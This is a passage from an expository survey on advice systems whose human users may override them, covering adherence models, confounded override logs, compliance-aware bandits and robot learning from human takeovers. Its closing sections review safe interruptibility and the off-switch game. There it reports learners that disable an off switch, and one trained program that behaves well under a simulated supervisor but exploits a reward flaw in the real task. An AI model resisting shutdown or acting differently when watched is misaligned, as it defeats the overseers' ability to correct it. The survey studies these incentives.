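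Their algorithm estimates each driver's behaviour separately from the behaviour of the road, so it can pool what it learns about the road across drivers. In simulations, it did about as well as a general-purpose algorithm with a single driver and much better with ten different drivers. It learned to let the machine drive in light traffic, which the machine had been trained for, and to hand over to the human in heavy traffic.

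Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that switching doesn't change how people drive, and acknowledge that this is often false. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) drop the assumption in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, where "triage" means choosing which decisions the machine makes. They also train the machine's driving policy together with the switching policy, so that the machine gets better at the situations it will face. Training begins with records of the human driving alone and continues with the two sharing control.

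In one scenario, the simulated human briefly overlooks other cars just after a switch in control. A machine with a fixed driving policy hands over at a bad time, and the human drives into a cell with a car. The jointly trained system keeps control in the same situation. In another scenario, where the human wants to stay in charge and machine control is penalized, the machine drives about 25% of the time, compared with about 45% in a scenario without the penalty. The machine also detects obstacles better in the scenario with the penalty, so the penalty alone may have had a larger effect than these figures suggest.

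The distracted-driver scenario also matters for advice. Someone who has followed a navigation app for an hour may not know where they are when it stops giving directions, so they could make worse decisions than a driver who never had the app.

| Design | What the learner chooses | What carries a cost | Assumption about adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Advise or stay silent | Each recommendation | Any rate, but fixed over time |
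| Jacq and colleagues | Act or leave it to the default policy | Each action | Always 1 |
| Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues | Who has control | Control and switching | None needed, since whoever has control acts |
| Straitouri and colleagues | Who has control, and how the machine acts | Control | None needed, but switching may change the human |

### When too much advice lowers adherence

All four designs need someone to set the costs by hand. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, derive the cost of over-advising from a model of how people react to it. Adherence in their model changes with experience:

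- If the person would have been right without the advice, adherence falls by 30%.
- If they would have been wrong, adherence rises by 30% of its distance from 1, whether or not they followed the advice.
- If the system is silent, adherence stays the same after a correct decision and rises after a mistake.

The simulated person is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Five unnecessary recommendations in a familiar situation cut adherence from 1 to 0.17, so the person ignores most of the advice when an unfamiliar situation arrives. The best policy therefore stays silent in familiar situations.

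In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, people were right 91% of the time under this policy, compared with 85% when the system always advised and 77% when it never did. In the broader simulations with the same settings, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, so the policy's lead over always advising shrank from 6 percentage points to 3. When people were right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to advise every time, because the advice was useful often enough to keep them listening.

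Steyvers and Mayer had no behavioural data, and their model assumes that the system is never wrong and that people can tell what they would have done without its advice. People who can't tell may credit the system with decisions they would have got right on their own, and unnecessary advice would then do less harm.

Chen, Balazadeh Meresht, Straitouri and their colleagues also used only simulated humans, and Jacq and colleagues' experiments involved no humans, real or simulated. Two experiments from 2026 test selective advice on real people. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), participants did classification tasks under a low or a high budget for help, and a learned policy chose when to show it. The policy helped more when people followed the advice, as the one-step test predicts. This result supports the test only modestly, because people who follow advice may differ in other ways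 from those who don't.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compares people who get advice on all eight tasks with people who get it on six. The advice is always correct, and the system withholds it at random instead of when it would be least useful. The design therefore isolates how people react to a system that is sometimes silent. Chen and colleagues leave out this reaction by treating adherence as fixed.

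Silence carries no information when it is random, but a deployed system withholds advice for a reason, which people will try to guess. A physician who gets no recommendation may conclude that her dose matches the one the system would recommend. Under the one-step test, the system may instead have withheld a better dose because she rarely follows its advice. If she becomes less careful as a result, her decisions without advice will no longer match the baseline the learner measured. Showing the recommendation on request would let her check without interrupting anyone who doesn't ask.

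## What the learner can infer from an override

In most of the models so far, an override lowers the learner's estimate of adherence and has no other effect. This is reasonable if people ignore advice for reasons unrelated to the case, such as being in a hurry. But a physician who refuses a dose may have noticed that the patient has stopped eating. Her refusal is then evidence about the patient, and a learner that counts it only as non-adherence discards that evidence.

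Let $u$ stand for anything the person can see and the learner can't. Overrides are noise if their probability doesn't depend on $u$:

$$P(\text{override} \mid s, a^{\text{rec}}, u) = P(\text{override} \mid s, a^{\text{rec}})$$

The mixture formula assumes this. If the equation fails, an override carries information about $u$. The override may still be a mistake, since people can notice something real and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

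### Merchants who kept the products

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores. Merchants at head office could keep the products, and they overrode 71.24% of the recommendations. For 12 months, and for more than 30,000 products, the retailer ignored the overrides in a random selection of stores and let them stand in others.

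The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average because the vast majority of the parts were mature or declining, and the merchants did worse than the software on those. They did better than the software on parts in their growth stage, where George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports a gain of more than 23%.

The merchants probably had private information. The software forecast demand from sources such as local car registrations, the weather and each product's history, but a new product has almost no history. While a car is under warranty, dealers supply its replacement parts, which they buy from the manufacturers. The manufacturers therefore see early demand that doesn't appear in the retailer's data, and the researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers exchange such information all the time.

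A learner that counted every override toward $1-\theta$ would miss this pattern. It could plan around the merchants' habits, but it would still recommend removing new products that they were right to keep. Following the merchants on growth-stage products and the software on the rest should beat following either one for every product. This improvement comes from something the merchants know, but deviations can also improve results by accident, as in the earlier planning example where a mixture beat both of its policies.

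### Why comparing followed and rejected advice misleads

The retailer could measure the value of overrides because it ignored some of them at random. Most organisations have only a log of what people chose, so comparing the cases where people followed the advice with those where they rejected it may be misleading.

Suppose a hospital's system recommends a treatment for a random half of its patients and makes no recommendation for the others. Physicians can see how ill each patient is, but the system can't. They treat the sickest patients with or without a recommendation, never treat the healthiest, and treat those in between only if the system recommends it.

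| Patients | Share | Treated without advice | Treated with advice | Recovery if untreated | Recovery if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest | 20% | Yes | Yes | Never observed | 30% |
| In between | 40% | No | Yes | 40% | 60% |
| Healthiest | 40% | No | No | 70% | Never observed |

The treatment raises recovery by 20 points for patients of intermediate severity, the only ones whose treatment depends on the system's advice. But among all patients for whom the system recommends treatment, 50% recover when the physician follows the advice and 70% recover when she rejects it. A learner that compares these figures wrongly concludes that the treatment lowers recovery by 20 points, because the patients in the rejected cases were healthier from the start. This is an example of *confounding*, in which a hidden factor, here severity, affects both the choice and the outcome.

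The earlier claim about updating from implemented actions needs a qualification. If the learner recommends 10 units and the physician gives 8, the outcome is a fair observation of the effect of 8 units only if she had no private reason for choosing 8. Otherwise, it shows the effect only on the kind of patient for whom she chooses 8.

### Randomised recommendations as an instrument

The hospital can avoid the problem by comparing patients according to what the system *recommended*, which it chose at random. Recommending the treatment raises its use from 20% to 60% and recovery from 50% to 58%. If the advice works only by changing who gets treated, the whole gain of 8 points comes from the 40% of patients whose treatment changed. The effect on those patients is therefore

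$$\frac{0.58 - 0.50}{0.60 - 0.20} = \frac{0.08}{0.40} = 0.20$$

or 20 percentage points. The recommendation serves as an *instrument*, a variable that influences the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. The ratio is called the Wald estimator, and it relies on four assumptions.

- The system recommends the treatment at random, so the two groups of patients are alike.
- The recommendation changes how often physicians use the treatment. If it changes this only slightly, the estimate becomes very imprecise.
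- The recommendation affects recovery only through the treatment, which is the exclusion restriction from the first section. If seeing a recommendation also led physicians to examine patients more carefully, and this alone raised recovery by 2 points, the true effect of the treatment would be $0.06/0.40$, or 15 points.
- No physician does the opposite of what the system recommends.

Contrary physicians can make the formula overstate the treatment's benefit. Suppose 50% of patients get the treatment only when the system recommends it, and 10% get it only when the system doesn't. Use still rises by 40 points. If the treatment helps the first group by 10 points and harms the second by 30, recovery rises by $0.5 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 30 = 8$ points, and the formula again gives 20, twice the benefit to the first group.

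Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate needs a lot of data. With 1,000 patients in each half, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 31 points.

If overrides were noise, comparing followed and rejected advice would give about $+20$ points, as the other estimate does. It gives $-20$ instead, so the physicians are responding to something the system can't see or one of the four assumptions is wrong.

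The hospital can't tell from the log whether the overrides are right. Under the four assumptions, it can work out every recovery rate in the table except the two it never observes. One of these is how often the healthiest patients would recover with treatment, and they are the patients for whom physicians override the recommendation. If that rate is 90%, each override lowers the patient's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, but if it is 60%, each override raises that chance by 10 points. The log would look the same in both cases, however many patients it contained.

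### Best recommendation or best treatment?

A learner usually has to give advice while it is still collecting data. The simplest such problem is a *multi-armed bandit*, in which the learner chooses an option, sees the reward and moves on to a new case, with no state carried over. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (Kallus, 2017) studies bandits whose options are recommendations. Each person has a compliance type that lists which treatment they would take under each recommendation. A *complier* takes the recommended treatment, and an *always-taker* takes the same treatment whatever the learner recommends. The learner sees which treatment the person takes and how well it works, but it never sees the person's type.

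Partial compliance leaves several benchmarks to choose from when measuring regret.

| Kind of regret | Benchmark | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-to-treat | Always giving the best single recommendation | Ordinary bandit algorithms keep it low |
| Static treatment | Giving everyone the treatment that is best on average | Can be negative |
| Latent-class | Giving each compliance type its best treatment | Usually grows in proportion to the number of cases, whatever the learner does |
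| Compliers' | Giving compliers their best treatment and ignoring everyone else | Can grow in proportion to the number of cases under ordinary algorithms |

With full compliance, all four are the same. One of Kallus's examples shows how much they can differ without it. Five-eighths of people are compliers, for whom treatments 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, −1 and 0. For the rest, the treatments are worth −4, 0 and −2. They take treatment 1 when the learner recommends 1 or 2, and treatment 2 when it recommends 3.

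| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of *recommending* it | −0.875 | −2.125 | 0 |
| Average value if everyone *took* it | −0.875 | −0.625 | −0.75 |
| Value for compliers | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The best recommendation is 3, the best treatment for everyone is 2, and the best treatment for compliers is 1. Recommending 3 is best because it leads non-compliers to take treatment 2. It yields 0.625 more per person than giving everyone treatment 2, which is why static treatment regret can be negative.

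Kallus proves that when the best recommendation differs from the compliers' best treatment, no algorithm can keep both intent-to-treat regret and compliers' regret low. Each time the learner recommends the compliers' best treatment, the population as a whole does worse than it could, and any other recommendation leaves the compliers worse off than they could be. The compromise advice described earlier involves the same conflict, since the best action was worth 10 but the best recommendation was an action worth 8.

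The conflict disappears when there are only two treatments and nobody does the opposite of what the learner recommends. Always-takers get the same treatment either way, so the recommendation affects only compliers, and the best treatment for them is also the best recommendation.

Kallus argues that compliers' regret is the right measure in a clinical trial, where the main aim is to find the best treatment. People outside the trial may also comply more once the trial has produced evidence. The case for minimising intent-to-treat regret is stronger for a system that advises a ward every day, because this regret measures how the ward's patients fare given what their physicians actually do.

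To keep compliers' regret low, Kallus assumes *homogeneity*: the average difference between any two treatments is the same for every compliance type. Let $\tilde\mu_z$ be the average outcome when the learner recommends $z$, $\mu_x$ the average outcome if everyone took treatment $x$, and $P_{zx}$ the share of people who take $x$ when the learner recommends $z$. Then

$$\tilde\mu_z = \sum_x P_{zx}\,\mu_x$$

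and the learner can solve these equations for the unknown $\mu_x$. In the hospital example they are

$$0.50 = 0.8\,\mu_{\text{untreated}} + 0.2\,\mu_{\text{treated}}, \qquad 0.58 = 0.4\,\mu_{\text{untreated}} + 0.6\,\mu_{\text{treated}}$$

which gives recovery rates of 46% if nobody gets the treatment and 66% if everyone does. The algorithms recommend the treatment with the highest estimate most of the time and try the others at a decreasing rate. Their compliers' regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. The guarantee depends on a tuning parameter that the designer can't set without knowing how strongly advice affects behaviour and how far apart the treatments are. Kallus's version that estimates these quantities along the way has no guarantee, though it did well in a simulated run.

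Under the homogeneity assumption, physicians may know more than the system about how ill a patient is, but not about how much a treatment will help that patient. The assumption therefore sets the two missing cells of the hospital table to 10% and 90%, which makes every refusal to treat count as a mistake. It is unsuitable if a designer expects physicians to refuse treatment for good reasons.

### Which action gets the credit

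Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, ask whether a learner should credit each outcome to the recommended action, to the implemented action, or only to advice that the person followed. In one of their examples, half of the patients are rich and always take a treatment, while the other half are poor and take it only when advised. The treatment lowers everyone's chance of a good outcome by 25 points, from 100% to 75% for the rich and from 50% to 25% for the poor. If the learner recommends it half the time, the three methods give these estimates:

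| Outcome credited to | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action | 50% | 62.5% |
| Implemented action | 58% | 50% |
| Followed advice only | 50% | 50% |

Only the first method correctly leads the learner to recommend against the treatment. The second makes the treatment look beneficial because the rich, who do well anyway, always take it. The third shows no difference. If the learner then recommended the treatment to everyone, about 1,250 more patients in every 10,000 would have a bad outcome.

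But a learner that credits the recommended action learns slowly, as the section on update rules explained. When outcomes depend on the treatment and not on who takes it, crediting the implemented action is correct and faster. Della Penna and colleagues therefore combine the methods in HierarchicalBandit, which runs three learners, one for each method, and a fourth that learns which of them to use. Its regret grows at most with the square root of the number of cases.

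The ThompsonBounded algorithm adds Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is best, judged by outcomes credited to recommendations. The algorithm makes two such picks. If they disagree, the evidence is still unclear and HierarchicalBandit chooses instead. As evidence accumulates, the picks agree more often, so regret grows only logarithmically.

Della Penna and colleagues simulated trials of 10,000 patients using data from the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin and heparin. Compared with assigning treatments at random, HierarchicalBandit saved 9.2 more lives per trial, ThompsonBounded 8.9 and ordinary Thompson sampling 7.9. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the gain over ordinary Thompson sampling is only about one life per 10,000 patients. The trial's records don't fully show what non-compliant patients took, so the researchers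 assumed that those in the aspirin trial took the opposite of what they were assigned. Crediting the implemented action did better than either combined method on these data, but the example shows that a designer can't rely on this.

### Overrides in a sequence of decisions

Both papers treat each case as a single decision. When the learner advises on the same patient many times, confounding in one decision can bias the estimates for others. If a Q-learning table of implemented actions overestimates the value of a treatment in one state, it also overestimates the value of earlier actions that lead to that state.

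Crediting recommendations still works if the hidden factor is redrawn at every step, because the human's response is then a fixed part of the surrogate MDP. But the factor often persists. A patient who was frail on Monday is usually still frail on Tuesday, so the recorded state leaves out something that affects what happens next.

Past overrides can supply part of what is missing. Suppose 20% of patients are frail, and physicians override a standard dose for 80% of frail patients and 10% of the others. After one override, the probability that the patient is frail rises to

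$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The next recommendation should probably be a lower dose. A learner that treats overrides as noise would leave the probability at 20% and recommend the standard dose again. A simple way to use the information in overrides is to include recent ones in the state, as Dave and colleagues did for their machine operator. The learner can then find out from later outcomes what those overrides predict.

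Before giving advice, the learner could ask what the person intends to do, which would provide the same kind of evidence without waiting for an override. Both bandit papers discuss a similar method by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), which estimates the value of each action separately for people with each inclination, including actions that go against the inclination. This requires cases in which people acted against their inclination, and Della Penna and colleagues point out that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical.

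### When a person takes over from a robot

Robot training reverses the usual roles, so the program acts by default and a person watching it takes control when something is about to go wrong. Each takeover shows that the person judged the program to be doing badly, and gives an example of what to do instead. Most methods for learning from takeovers treat both as informative but differ in how much they rely on the example.

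Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, trust it completely. Their method needs no reward function. It keeps two replay buffers, one for steps where the program acted alone and one for takeovers. A takeover record holds the state, the program's proposed action $a_n$, the human's action $a_h$ and the next state. Training pushes the value of the human's action towards $+1$ and the value of the rejected action towards $-1$ by minimising

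$$\big(Q(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2$$

For steps in either buffer, it also pulls $Q(s,a)$ towards $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the Q-learning target without a reward. This second term spreads the human's judgments to earlier steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if an action leads to a state where the best action has a value of 1, the first action's value moves towards 0.9. Each training batch draws equally from the two buffers, so the rare takeovers aren't outnumbered by thousands of ordinary steps.

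Giving a reward of $+1$ for human actions and $-1$ for rejected ones seems simpler, but the learner can't use the $-1$. Nobody carries out the rejected action, so the learner never sees what it leads to and has no transition to attach the $-1$ to. That leaves only the $+1$, which the learner can get by driving badly enough that the person takes over. Peng and colleagues found that training this way taught the learner nothing useful, however much help it got.

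In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, their program reached its destination in 86% of test runs after 40,000 training steps, 14,600 of them under human control. The best ordinary reinforcement learner reached 82% after a million steps with a hand-written reward. Without the term that spreads values to earlier steps, the program's success rate fell to 22%. In CARLA, the simulator from the lane-change study, the program succeeded 73% of the time after 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them under human control. In the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, it learned the driving task in 16 minutes, with 1,200 steps of human control.

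How well people take over depends partly on the program. When Peng and colleagues gave it a randomised policy in CARLA, the car swerved unpredictably and people found it hard to react in time. Success dropped to 20%, although people had taken control for almost twice as many steps.

The method also treats every step without a takeover as approved, even if the person was distracted. It assumes that the human always demonstrates a desired action, although Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor demonstrations damage learning. Two methods from September 2026 do not make this second assumption.

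### Learning from imperfect corrections

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, start with a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They freeze this model and train a small policy to adjust the movements it proposes. After each takeover, BEE stores both the proposal and the correction, and a separate model learns to predict how a person would correct a given proposal. For each dimension of the movement, such as the angle of one joint, it predicts an average correction and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The policy then maximises estimated return, with a penalty for straying far from the original proposal, while aiming to keep

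$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

where $a_i$ is the policy's movement in dimension $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted corrected movement and $D$ is the number of dimensions. The limit is strict where people make the same correction every time and loose where their corrections vary. On the phone-charging task, the spread of the corrections differed by a factor of about three between joints. A deviation of a given size therefore counts about nine times as much in the most consistent joint as in the least consistent one.

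Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with RLT, an earlier method that overwrites the stored proposal with the human's correction. They trained both methods for the same number of episodes.

| Task | Success before training | Success with RLT | Success with BEE | Training steps under human control with BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58.3% | 100% | 12.2% |
| Hanging a snack packet on a rack | 0% | 21.7% | 85% | 17.0% |
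| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90% | 27.4% |

Simply imitating the corrections lowered success on the charger task from 90% to 63.3%. When the correction model wasn't given the proposed action, BEE did worse at hanging the packet than a version with no correction model. A hospital log that records the doses given but not the doses recommended is missing the same information.

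Consistency is only a rough guide to whether a correction is right, so BEE's rule could backfire. If the right correction depends on a bend in the cable that the operator sees but the cameras miss, the corrections would look inconsistent in the learner's data, and BEE would loosen its limit where the operator knows more. BEE would also strictly enforce a mistake that people made every time.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on successful outcomes as well as corrections. It learns a reference action for each state, and an estimate of that action's value, from demonstrations and takeovers that ended in success. It penalizes the main learner for valuing the reference action below this estimate, but not for valuing it above. When a person intervenes, the method lowers the values of up to ten preceding actions relative to the reference action. At ten actions per second, these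 cover up to one second before the takeover. Some of them may have been fine, especially if the person reacted slowly.

It also draws a "fence" around the actions people have taken in similar situations. A learned score $H(s,a)$ measures how close an action is to these, and an action is inside the fence if it scores at least 90% as high as the reference action. Inside the fence, the policy maximizes value with no penalty for differing from the human. Outside it, the method sets an action's value below that of the reference action and reduces it further as the action gets further away.

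Luo and colleagues tested ReF-HIL on a real robot arm, with 20 demonstrations per task and takeovers during training. It succeeded in 100% of trials at pushing a block into position and unscrewing a bottle cap, 95% at fitting a gear and at routing two cables, and 91.7% at inserting a plug. Reaching 90% success took 18 to 63 minutes of active training. A method that imitates corrections came closest at pushing the block, with 86.7%, but succeeded in only 5% of trials at the plug and cable tasks.

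On the cable task, adding an imitation penalty inside the fence cut success from 90% to 45% after about 70 minutes, though each version was trained only once. The fence itself can also hurt performance. Removing it raised success at fitting the gear from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the time per attempt.

These results suggest that a learner can often start its search from a human action and find a better one. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) report a similar finding in *SHaRe-RL*, where a robot inserted industrial connectors with clearances of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. Within three hours of training with human takeovers, the robot was faster than a skilled human demonstrator.

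The comparisons probably overstate the advantage over some rival methods, which may need much more training than they received in these experiments. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, two rival methods without the pretrained movement model never succeeded, and the operator had to control the robot more than 90% of the time.

### Testing whether overrides are right

To decide between the two readings of an override, a designer needs to know whether it led to a better outcome than the advice would have. For the cases where people override, this is

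$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(a^{\text{imp}}) - Y(a^{\text{rec}}) \;\big|\; \text{override}\,\big]$$

where $Y(a)$ is the outcome if the person takes action $a$. If $\Delta$ is positive, people are acting on something that the learner lacks. If it is zero or negative, the overrides don't improve on the advice, even if they reflect something real.

Nobody observes $Y(a^{\text{rec}})$ after an override. Kesavan and Kushwaha solved this problem by carrying out the recommendation anyway in randomly chosen stores. A robotics lab can return a simulator to the moment before a takeover and try both actions. A designer should also estimate $\Delta$ separately for each kind of case. If the car-parts retailer had gone by the average alone, it would have banned overrides and lost the merchants' gains on new products.

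A hospital can't force physicians to give a treatment they have refused, but the system could ask them to reconsider after a random half of overrides. In the earlier example, 70% of the patients whose physicians reject the treatment recover. Suppose physicians who are asked to reconsider treat 20% of these patients, and recovery across the whole group they were asked about falls to 68%. By the instrument formula, the treatment changes recovery among the 20% by $-0.02/0.20$, or $-10$ points, so the physicians were right to refuse it for them. If recovery rose to 74% instead, the treatment would add 20 points and those overrides would have been mistakes.

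This measures only the cases where physicians are willing to change their minds, so it provides little evidence about their firmest refusals. The hospital would also need roughly 4,000 overrides in each half to distinguish a fall of 2 points from chance.

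## Should a learner adapt to being overruled?

A hospital often can't run the experiments that would show whether its physicians' overrides are right, so the designer has to decide how the learner should treat overrides that nobody can explain. The methods in the earlier sections have the learner account for these overrides when it plans. Research on *safe interruptibility* studies how people can stop or redirect a learning system without distorting what it learns. Its goal is instead for the system to learn as if nobody would ever overrule it again.

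*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting a box indoors, because carrying is more important. But half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so a trip outside yields only 0.5 on average. A robot that learns from these averages stays indoors and sorts boxes. The person only meant to keep the robot dry, but the intervention changed what the robot learned to do.

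An adherence-aware learner would stay indoors too, and its designer would count this as a success. The two approaches even use the same formula. In slightly different notation, Orseau and Armstrong's interrupted policy is

$$\pi_{\text{interrupted}} = \iota(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}} + \bigl(1-\iota(s)\bigr)\,\pi$$

where $\iota(s)$ is the probability of an interruption in state $s$ and $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is what happens during one. With $\iota = 1-\theta$ and the baseline as $\pi_{\text{int}}$, this is the effective policy. Adherence-aware methods choose $\pi$ to make the whole mixture perform well. Orseau and Armstrong want $\pi$ to be the policy that would be best on its own.

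### When the learner's objective is wrong

In the five-state example with $\theta = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the learner advises against State 2 because people there tend to move on to State 5, which the learner scores at 0 per step. Suppose this score is wrong, and State 5 is really worth $x$ per step to the human.

The adapting learner recommends the baseline, so nobody reaches State 5 and the human gets 0.5 whatever $x$ is. A learner that ignores overrides recommends going through State 2 to State 4. Some people move to State 5 instead, and the average return is $0.43 + 0.105x$.

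| Learner | State 5 worth 0 | State 5 worth 1 | State 5 worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to overrides, scores State 5 at 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ignores overrides, scores State 5 at 0 | 0.43 | 0.535 | 0.64 |
| Adapts to overrides, knows the true value | 0.50 | 0.535 | 0.99 |

Adapting is better by 0.07 if the learner's score is right, but ignoring overrides is better by 0.035 if State 5 is as good as State 4. The two approaches are equal when State 5 is worth two-thirds per step.

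Ignoring overrides helps here only because of where the mistake is. If the learner is right about State 5 but wrong about State 2, which gives the human a reward of −0.1 instead of 0.1, ignoring overrides returns 0.36 and adapting still returns 0.5. The last row of the table shows that ignoring overrides is a poor substitute for knowing what the human values.

The adapting learner also never collects the data that would reveal its mistake. It never sends anyone to State 2, so nobody overrules it there, and its log contains no evidence that State 5 is better than estimated. With the other learner, 21% of people end up in State 5, and somebody can notice that they are doing well.

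### Learning as if no override will happen again

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, for any rule for when to interrupt it and any behaviour during the interruptions, there is a schedule of interruption probabilities, rising towards 1, under which its own policy still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The strong version requires the shortfall in value to go to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the shortfall's average over time.

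Q-learning is safely interruptible because its target uses the best next action, regardless of which action is actually taken. SARSA is not, because its target uses the next action in the log, which may come from an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the target's next action from the learner's own policy.

Q-learning on implemented actions is the one method that passes this test, although it was the only method in the section on update rules that gave the wrong recommendation at $\theta = 0.7$. If the designer logs recommended actions instead, Q-learning learns the surrogate MDP and fails the test. Whether the system adapts to being overruled therefore depends on which action the designer logs.

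The proof assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge, and that every state can be reached from every other. One of the usual conditions is that every action occurs in every state infinitely often, which can fail if a person always interrupts in some state. So the system must sometimes ignore the stop button, especially early on. In one schedule that works, the learner explores with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state and obeys the button with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose there are two actions, the operator presses the button on every visit, and the button forces the action the learner already prefers. The learner then tries the other action only about five times in the first 10,000 visits.

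An advised physician needs no such schedule if she follows each kind of recommendation at least occasionally. But if she always refuses a certain dose for a certain kind of patient, the learner never observes that dose in those patients, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function. Their theorem protects a correct objective from the side effects of interventions, but it doesn't help correct a wrong one. In the example above, Q-learning would keep recommending State 4 from State 2 no matter how often people chose State 5 and did better there.

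They also acknowledge that a system should prepare for some interruptions. If a robot shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand. They suggest that such cases may need a completely different solution.

### Which algorithms respond to overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to many more kinds of intervention. Its *modified-action MDP* is an ordinary MDP plus the probability $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. The mixture formula is a special case. $P_A$ can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects a program before letting it run.

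A learner can avoid interventions in two ways. It can steer towards states where they are less likely or less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an *adversarial state incentive*. The learner can also change its present choice so that the intervention isn't triggered, and they call the incentive to do that an *adversarial policy incentive*. The quantity a learner optimises determines which of these incentives it can have.

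| Quantity the algorithm optimises | Example | Can steer towards states with fewer interventions | Can change its current choice to avoid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward received | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Value, given the next action carried out | SARSA | Yes | No |
| Value, given the next action the learner would choose | Modified SARSA | No | No |
| Value, given the best next action | Q-learning | No | No |

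Evolution strategies try out many versions of a policy and keep whatever earns the most, without modelling the environment.

Adherence-aware Q-learning belongs with SARSA because its target averages over the actions the person might take next. This matches the planning result that the chance of an override matters for later recommendations but not for the current one. A learner that picks compromise advice belongs in the top row because it adjusts the current recommendation to how likely people are to accept it. The word "adversarial" is fair only if the override would have protected something. Steering a forgetful patient away from a drug that needs careful timing has the same formal structure, but few people would object to it.

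Two of Langlois and Everitt's experiments show why a single rule for all interventions doesn't work. In one, a supervisor may stop a robot on its way to a goal unless the robot first disables its off switch. In the other, the robot can pick up a small reward by drinking a bottle of whisky, after which many of its moves are random. Robots trained with Q-learning or the modified SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with ordinary SARSA or evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Each algorithm either accounted for modified actions in both experiments or ignored them in both.

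The same two cases arise when a system advises a person. A tired driver who misses turnings is like the robot after the whisky, and the navigation system should plan for missed turnings. A driver who refuses to enter a flooded road is more like the supervisor with the off switch.

In a third experiment, a supervisor ran the program in simulation and stopped it in the real task if it had exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning exploited it in both, so the supervisor kept stopping it and it received little reward. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behaviour arguably preferable because it makes the faulty reward obvious.

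These results describe what each algorithm converges to in small problems where the values are stored in a table. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search over policies directly can easily be made safely interruptible.

### A reason to defer

A learner that ignores overrides doesn't resist correction, but it has no incentive to favor it either. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the objective can provide that incentive.

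Their game has a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what the action is worth to her. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth $+4$ with probability 0.6 and $-5$ with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

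$$0.6 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 5 = 0.4$$

on average. If the robot waits for a human who makes the right decision with probability $p$, the average is

$$0.6 \times p \times 4 - 0.4 \times (1-p) \times 5 = 4.4p - 2$$

Waiting is better when $p$ is above about 0.55. If the human is always right, waiting is worth 2.4, six times as much as acting. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also represents the human's reliability as a single probability in its version of the game.

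An advice system can't act for itself, but it makes a similar choice when it decides whether to lead a person to a point where they might overrule it. The most relevant result for such a system is from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who show that a robot never gains by deferring to a human who decides at random. If she allows the action with probability 0.7 regardless of its value, waiting yields $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$, less than the 0.4 from acting at once, so the robot should act.

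The mixture formula describes exactly this human, because in it, overrides don't depend on whether the advice is right. An adherence-aware learner therefore has no reason to value being overruled, no matter how uncertain it is about the objective.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat the case between perfect judgment and pure chance. Let $\pi_H(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$ to her. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

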